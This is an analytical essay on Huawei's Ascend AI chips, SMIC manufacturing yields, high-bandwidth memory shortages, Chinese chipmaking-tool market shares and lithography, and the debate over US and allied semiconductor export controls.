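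The presence of 910Bs in Chinese data centres is therefore weak evidence of how many SMIC could make. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published in December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations suggested that TSMC might have made nearly all the 910B and 910C dies, and SMIC few or none. However, Allen's sources described SMIC's yield on the 910B in some detail, which suggests that SMIC was making at least some. Huawei's orders from TSMC also fit Feldgoise and Dohmen's view that SMIC's capacity was a serious limit, because Huawei would have had less reason to use front companies if it could get enough dies in China.

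According to CSIS, SMIC was processing about 20,000 7-nanometre wafers a month in early 2025. Its sources put the 910B's yield at 20%, or about 16 fully working dies out of 80 per wafer. Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* cited a *Financial Times* report of a nearly 40% yield for the 910C. Allen's sources rejected that figure, and he suggested that it might include working chips that performed below specification. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reported that an analyst at Mizuho, a Japanese bank, estimated the yield at about 30%. For comparison, Allen estimated that about 41.5% of the large 7-nanometre chips TSMC made for Nvidia in 2020 were free of defects.

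SMIC's capacity was growing, too. Allen reported that the company expected to reach 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, after acquiring American tools that other Chinese factories had stockpiled. A 910C contains two dies, and about 75% of them survived packaging. At a 20% yield, one wafer therefore gives about six finished chips, and 50,000 wafers would give 300,000 a month. SMIC would not use all its capacity this way, because it also makes Huawei's phone processors, which are smaller and yield better. Patel and colleagues estimated 45,000 wafers a month for the end of 2025 and 60,000 for 2026, and expected that SMIC would soon stop being the main limit on Ascend production.

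Feldgoise and Dohmen also misjudged the 910C. They saw that early documents listed 50 cores and later ones 24, and inferred that Huawei had reduced the chip's specifications to match the 910B, perhaps because of manufacturing problems. The chip Huawei shipped has 48 matrix cores, 24 on each of two dies, as Huawei described in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). *AMLA* (2025), a paper on programming the chip, lists 192 megabytes of shared cache and 1.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth for each die, the same as a 910B. The later documents probably listed the cores on only one die.

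With two dies, the 910C has a theoretical speed of about 800 TFLOPS, roughly 80% of the H100's. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, reportedly found that the chip delivered about 60% of an H100's performance when running trained models and was unattractive for training new ones.

### Memory becomes the limit

The study barely covered where Huawei would get its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which now limits production more than SMIC does. Each 910C needs eight stacks. The United States announced controls on HBM exports to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, according to Patel and colleagues. They estimated China's purchases from all suppliers at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

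China's own production was far smaller. Patel and his co-authors expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs that year if it had enough memory for all the dies China could produce. This is closer to the comparison the 2024 study lacked, but it covers only the memory controls and depends on a forecast of SMIC's output.

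They also predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign memory. Epoch AI's later estimate for that year is 1.5 million, which it divides as follows:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower type, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
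| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The forecast for Chinese HBM was about right, but Huawei avoided part of the shortage by designing a chip, the 950PR, that does not need HBM. The chip handles the stage when a model reads the prompt, which depends less on memory speed than generating the answer does. Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as its own kind of HBM, but Epoch AI inferred from the chip's bandwidth and a purported photograph that it is closer to the memory in phones and laptops. Epoch AI called its own smuggling figures highly speculative.

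The two dies in the 950's processor measure about 400 square millimetres each, against about 665 for those in the 910C. Epoch AI's likely explanation is that Huawei now depends much more on SMIC and chose smaller dies to improve the yield. Feldgoise and Dohmen had looked for this kind of adjustment in the 910B, but it seems to have come two generations later. The change made the processor slower on 16-bit numbers. According to *Ascend 910*, a set of technical notes on the series, the best 950DT reaches 547 TFLOPS, about a third less than the 910C. Unlike the 910C, it can also use faster 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats.

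### Whether Huawei is catching up

Feldgoise and Dohmen did not estimate how many chips Huawei made, so the production figures here come from other sources, and those for 2025 vary widely. The US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips. McGuire reported that people familiar with Huawei's plans put the company's output at 300,000 to 400,000. The Mizuho analyst forecast 700,000 Ascends, Patel and his co-authors forecast 805,000, and Epoch AI later settled on 800,000. Some of the difference may come from whether an estimate includes chips with TSMC dies.

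Huawei is far behind Nvidia even in the high estimates. Epoch AI converts each company's output into the number of H100s that would have the same computing speed. Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 equal 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million equal 23 million, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. McGuire had similarly put Huawei at 4% in 2026, even if it made 2 million chips.

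The gap between individual chips is also growing. In 4-bit calculations, Nvidia's B300 is about seven times as fast as Huawei's 950, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead to reach 17.5 times in 2027. Without the most advanced lithography machines, SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking layers of circuits, but it doesn't plan to do this in an Ascend chip until 2030.

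Huawei argues that its chips should not be compared one by one. "We are closing the gap by innovating chip architectures," Guo Ping, who chairs its supervisory board, told new employees, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 of the 910C chips through a fast network, whereas Nvidia's comparable system joins 72 processors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* called this design "arguably a generation ahead" of what Nvidia and AMD were selling in 2025. Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, also thinks that better packaging, networking and software are narrowing the effective gap. Epoch AI agrees that Huawei competes best with large systems, but notes that Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge its newest ones. Systems of thousands of chips cannot give every pair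 of chips a full-speed connection, so their performance depends heavily on the software and the task.

On 17 September 2026, Huawei moved the launch of the 960DT, the first version of its next chip, forward by three quarters to early 2027, according to *Ascend 910*. Huawei originally planned for the 960 to be twice as fast as the 950, which would roughly match Nvidia's H100 on 8-bit numbers about four years after the H100 began shipping. But launching earlier does not provide more memory. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at the same event that supply could not keep up. Huawei had recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, blaming a shortage of components.

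Huawei is clearly gaining ground in China. Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that, in June 2026, Huawei and the Chinese chip designer Cambricon were on course to dominate the country's market for AI server chips as Nvidia retreated. Huawei can gain ground there even as its technical gap with Nvidia widens, because Chinese customers can rarely buy Nvidia's best chips. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models. But DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still rely largely on Nvidia for training. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run.

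## Chinese toolmakers, allied coordination and whether the controls work

SMIC makes Huawei's processors largely with American, Japanese and Dutch machines. If Chinese companies could supply equally good ones, foreign governments would lose most of their influence over how many advanced chips China produces. To find out how close China is to that point, Feldgoise and Dohmen studied who sells the world's chipmaking tools. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive* (2025) covers 2019 to 2024, and *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026) adds figures for 2025.

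### Market share by type of tool

Besides the tools that deposit and etch films, factories use polishing tools to flatten the wafer dozens of times as they build up a chip's layers, and cleaning tools to remove leftover light-sensitive chemical after printing.

| Tool | China's share of world sales, 2019 to 2024 | China's share, 2025 | Largest suppliers, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing | Up 8 points | 12.6% | United States 60% |
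| Etching and cleaning | Under 3% to almost 9% | 10.2% | In dry etching, United States 59%, Japan 29% |
| Deposition | 2% to 7% | 9.8% | United States 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11% |
| Lithography | Almost no change | 0.2% | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% |

A handful of companies account for most of the gains. Hwatsing, which Tsinghua University's holding company and the city of Tianjin founded in 2013, made nearly all the progress in polishing. China's share of that market rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023. In physical vapour deposition, one of the main ways to coat a wafer, NAURA's share of the world market rose from 1% to 10% in five years.

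Chinese companies have done less well with some of the tools that matter most for advanced chips. In 2024, China had less than 1% of the market for atomic layer deposition tools, which build up a film one layer of atoms at a time, as the newest transistors require. Dry etching, which matters more for advanced chips than etching with liquids, is an exception. NAURA and AMEC each took about 5% of that $18.5 billion market. Feldgoise and Dohmen put China's overall gain in dry etching market share at 8 percentage points in one passage and 9 in another.

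Some of the most striking market shares are in small markets. China and Japan tied for first place in dry stripping tools, with 35% each, but the whole market was worth about $300 million. The leading supplier, Mattson Technology, is based in the United States but counts as Chinese because a Beijing company bought it in 2016. The study draws on the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Supply Chain Explorer*, a CSET database that assigns each firm to the country where its ultimate parent is headquartered.

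In 2025 China's largest gain in market share was in ion implanters, which shoot charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Its share of these tools rose by 2.8 percentage points, after five years of decline. Its share of deposition tools rose another 2.4 points. But China lost share in every major category of assembly, testing and packaging tools, including testing and advanced packaging, where the first study had found gains. Chinese companies' sales in these categories may not have fallen, since the market may have grown faster than they did.

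The figures rest on revenue that toolmakers report to TechInsights, which supplements those reports with public information and modelling. Feldgoise and Dohmen call market share a lagging indicator of innovation and warn against using it to judge whether a company can make a particular machine. The figures also leave out tools that a conglomerate builds only for itself, so they would miss any machines that Huawei built and kept. This could matter because American Affairs (2026) describes a network of thousands of Huawei affiliates as one of the two groups developing Chinese chipmaking equipment.

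### Shares of the world market and of China's purchases

The database does not record where toolmakers sold their machines. Other analysts measure the share of China's demand that Chinese companies meet, and their numbers look far higher. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* puts the share at 23.2% in 2025, up from 8% in 2021.

The two kinds of figure are compatible. China accounted for about 37% of the world market for chipmaking tools in 2025, according to Silverado (2026), a Washington policy organisation. If Chinese toolmakers sold only at home, then:

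share of world sales = share of China's purchases × China's share of the world market

Multiplying 23.2% by 37% gives an overall share of about 8.6%. This fits what Dohmen and Feldgoise found for individual tools in 2025, with shares of roughly 10% to 13% in China's strongest categories and almost nothing in lithography.

The domestic share better measures how far China still depends on foreign suppliers. The world share measures how much of the global business those suppliers have lost, but it can rise because China builds more factories, even if Chinese toolmakers win no larger part of the orders. In Yole's figures, the domestic share nearly tripled in four years, so factory building cannot be the whole explanation for the rise in the world share.

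A third measure puts China further ahead. Wang (2026) reports in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* that Chinese machines made up about 35% of the tools installed at factories in China in 2025, up from about 25% a year earlier. The Korean newspaper ETNews (2026) reported the same 35%, and also that Chinese machines made up about 23% of new purchases by value. Both of its figures came from one Chinese research firm. Chinese machines are probably cheaper on average, so they make up a larger share of the equipment than of the spending.

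The lithography figures are harder to reconcile. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped* puts the domestic share at around 18%. If Chinese companies made 0.2% of world lithography sales and China bought 37% of the machines by value, they met only about 0.5% of China's demand. The 18% is therefore very unlikely to be a share of lithography spending. It may be a share of the number of machines, including cheap ones for old processes, or cover a broader category.

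### Lithography

Feldgoise and Dohmen called lithography "the critical chokepoint". Even in i-line machines, which print older kinds of chips with ultraviolet light, the Chinese company SMEE had only 4% of the market in 2024. Advanced factories need one of two harder technologies. Immersion machines use deep-ultraviolet light and a layer of water between lens and wafer, and factories can use them to make 7-nanometre chips by printing the same layer several times. Extreme-ultraviolet machines print finer patterns in one step, and the Netherlands has blocked ASML from selling them to China since 2019.

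War on the Rocks noted that SMIC made its 7-nanometre chips with imported deep-ultraviolet machines. China now has 343 immersion machines, including 270 from ASML that can produce chips of that generation, according to a report covered in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026).

In July 2026 China seemed to have begun making its own immersion lithography machines. The Straits Times (2026), citing a single source, reported that Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology was leading production. The state-owned company had delivered its first five machines, and chip factories were starting to test them for 28-nanometre production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). The first report of production cut ASML's market value by about $44 billion.

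Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* describes a plan for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with ASML's 130 a year. At 20 a year, Chinese suppliers would need about 17 years to match the number of immersion machines already in the country. They will presumably speed up, but first their machines have to print accurately and consistently in a working factory. In *Geopolitics & Lithography* (2026), TrendForce saw no near-term threat to ASML.

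A month before the production reports, Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, used ASML's history to estimate when China would make such machines on a commercial scale. They initially estimated the mid-2030s for immersion and the late 2030s for extreme ultraviolet. They acknowledged that China may move faster than ASML did, since its engineers can copy an approach that they know works and have heavy state support. Five machines under test do not refute the forecast, but twenty in reliable use by the end of 2027 would be a good reason to bring the immersion date forward.

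China also has a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine in Shenzhen. Former ASML engineers built it, partly with components from older ASML machines, according to a Reuters report cited by The Korea Times (2026). It had not produced any chips when Tom's Hardware examined the roadmap.

### When the United States acts alone

A Chinese factory that cannot buy an American machine has more reason to buy a Chinese one and help its maker improve it. Feldgoise and Dohmen thought the controls had "almost certainly contributed" to demand for Chinese tools. But if a Japanese or Dutch company sells an equivalent, the factory can buy that instead, and the American company loses the sale with very little effect on the factory.

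*Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that toolmakers from outside the United States substantially increased their revenue from restricted Chinese companies as Washington tightened its rules on American toolmakers. Between 2022 and 2024, companies now under restrictions accounted for 45% of the combined China revenue of four of the five toolmakers the committee examined. Some of those companies were not restricted when they bought the machines, so the 45% does not measure sales that broke the rules or even went against their purpose at the time.

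Market shares indicate where Washington most needs its allies. American companies had 86% of the world market for physical vapour deposition tools in 2024, so an American ban alone would deny China most of the supply. Dutch and Japanese companies together had 96% of the lithography market. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls on advanced tools in 2023, several months after the American ones, which gave Chinese factories time to place orders.

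Andre Barbe and Will Hunt argued in a 2022 CSET brief, *Preserving the Chokepoints*, that if the United States imposes controls alone, it may also encourage American toolmakers to move production abroad. That could weaken the chokepoint, which is useful to Washington because American companies hold it.

Recent trade figures are consistent with such a move. China's direct imports of American chipmaking equipment fell by more than 34% in 2025, to about $2 billion, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. Imports from Singapore rose by more than 17% to $5.7 billion, and those from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together earned nearly $19 billion in China in their 2025 financial years, according to index.vn's *China's imports of semiconductor manufacturing equipment rise from Southeast Asia*. Most of that revenue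 evidently came from goods and services supplied from outside the United States.

The figures do not show that export controls caused the shift, because tariffs and lower costs also favour Southeast Asia. A factory in Singapore does not automatically exempt a company from US rules either, since the foreign direct product rule can cover machines made abroad with American technology. The danger Barbe and Hunt described would be greater if the engineering and the suppliers moved as well.

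Feldgoise does not appear to have written about toolmakers moving abroad. He has written about the related subject of reshoring, or bringing chip production back to the United States, in a Carnegie article with Vishnu Kannan and a piece for *The Diplomat*. Both concerned the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that included $52 billion for American chip production and research. The Carnegie article covered the benefits and limits of reshoring, and therefore the need for allies.

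### The Foreign Affairs argument

In *The Limits of the China Chip Ban* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2024), Dohmen, Feldgoise and Charles Kupchan argued against relying too heavily on the controls. The Biden administration's stated aim was to slow China's military modernisation, but its officials also spoke of keeping America's economic and technological lead. The three writers argued that the controls would probably achieve neither aim for long.

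They began with the military. Tanks, missiles and most drones use older, well-tested chips that the controls do not cover. Advanced chips help with some tasks, such as designing missiles and training AI models, but the Chinese armed forces could use chips imported earlier, smuggled chips or larger numbers of weaker Chinese ones. They calculated, for example, that 3,500 smuggled H100s, about a quarter of 1% of Nvidia's expected shipments for 2024, could train a relatively advanced language model in 11 minutes.

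That figure is far too low for training a whole model. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 3,500 of them could do at most about 2.3 × 10²¹ operations in 11 minutes. OpenAI used about 3.1 × 10²³ to train GPT-3 in 2020, more than a hundred times as many. The 11 minutes probably come from an industry speed test in which a similar number of H100s completed a small part of GPT-3's training. At 40% of their top speed, 3,500 H100s would need between two and three days to do all of it. Their broader point still holds for a model of that size, but the best models of 2024 needed far more computing.

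They expected the controls to do more to hold back the Chinese economy. Once Chinese companies had used up their stockpiles, they would lack enough advanced chips to spread AI widely, and the United States would have an advantage until China could make its own chips and the tools for them. The controls could speed this up by directing Chinese factories' money to Chinese toolmakers, which would spend it on research. The authors gave no date but thought China would be able to make the necessary equipment "before long".

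Two technical trends might shorten America's advantage further. Chip designers were combining several weaker chips in one package, as Huawei later did with the 910C, and AI researchers were building capable models that needed less computing. The controls would also reduce the revenue that Western companies used to fund research, although the AI boom would soften the loss at first, and would deepen the division between the United States and China.

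The article recommended using the time gained by the controls to move ahead in technologies beyond today's chips. It did not call for Washington to abolish the controls. It described the CHIPS Act as a good start but argued that it paid mainly for gradual improvements. It called for more money for basic research and training, and for light-based, neuromorphic (brain-inspired) and quantum computing.

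### How the argument has held up

The prediction about Chinese demand has held up well. Yole expects domestic suppliers to meet 39% of China's demand for tools by 2030. It is harder to establish how much of this growth the controls caused. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out that replacing foreign chipmaking equipment was official Chinese policy before the United States restricted chip sales to the telecommunications company ZTE in April 2018. Beijing has since put large sums into toolmakers, and it unofficially requires chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware.

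China would therefore have built up its toolmakers anyway, though probably more slowly. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concluded that the controls had clearly accelerated the effort. Hwatsing's sales rose suddenly in 2023, just after the October 2022 controls, which fits that view. Yet demand has not been enough to produce good tools of every kind. Chinese factories have had strong reasons to want domestic lithography and atomic layer deposition machines, but Chinese companies still sell very few.

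"Before long" now looks too optimistic about China, at least for lithography. The feared damage to Western research budgets has not appeared either. World sales of chipmaking equipment rose by 15% to $135.1 billion in 2025, according to SEMI (2026), the industry's trade association. The first losses have appeared in Japan. Wang's *China's chip-equipment push starts to weigh on Japanese suppliers* (2026) reports that five large Japanese toolmakers' combined sales in China fell by 12% in the year to March 2026, and attributes the fall to competition from Chinese companies. Controls may have strengthened those competitors, but losing sales to them is a different problem from a government forbidding the sales.

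### Tighter or looser controls

Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked*, draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. They argue that the controls slowed China, and that older chipmaking equipment is now letting it narrow the gap in AI hardware. On this view, the main mistake was leaving too many machines outside the controls. SMIC's progress with immersion lithography machines supports their argument, as does Huawei's output, which remains a few per cent of Nvidia's and would be smaller if SMIC had never received those machines.

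Congress has moved in their direction. CSET noted a bipartisan bill in the House Foreign Affairs Committee that would widen the controls on tools and press allies to match them. @lithos_graphein (2026), who writes the pseudonymous blog *Lithography War*, reports that senators have attached the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. The act would ban all sales of immersion machines to China, and the Senate version would also stop companies from servicing the ones already there.

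Critics think Washington has already gone too far. RealClearWorld's *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China* (2025) argues that broad restrictions on American companies may do more harm than good. It says controls can work only if they slow China significantly and give the United States time to strengthen its own position, and that current policy falls short on both. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA do have a lot to lose, since each earned more than 30% of its revenue in China in fiscal 2025. But looser American rules would not necessarily bring back lost sales while Beijing wants half of each new factory's equipment to be Chinese.

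The disagreement is sharper over tools that China can already make than over lithography. A ban on polishing machines would probably shift orders to China's Hwatsing, whereas a ban on immersion lithography machines would leave Chinese factories with a domestic supplier that has delivered five of them. This favours narrow controls that the Netherlands and Japan also enforce. The case for broad American controls is weaker, especially where a foreign company could supply the tools instead.

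Ending service is a harder decision than banning sales. A sales ban would leave China with some 340 immersion machines, and ASML's engineers and spare parts help keep the company's own machines running. Without that support, SMIC's output could fall well before Shanghai Aishengna could replace the machines. But Chinese factories would also have a strong reason to learn to repair the machines themselves, and what they learned could help Chinese companies build better ones. How quickly they could do so is uncertain, and Washington could not easily restore ASML's position if ending service turned out to be a mistake.
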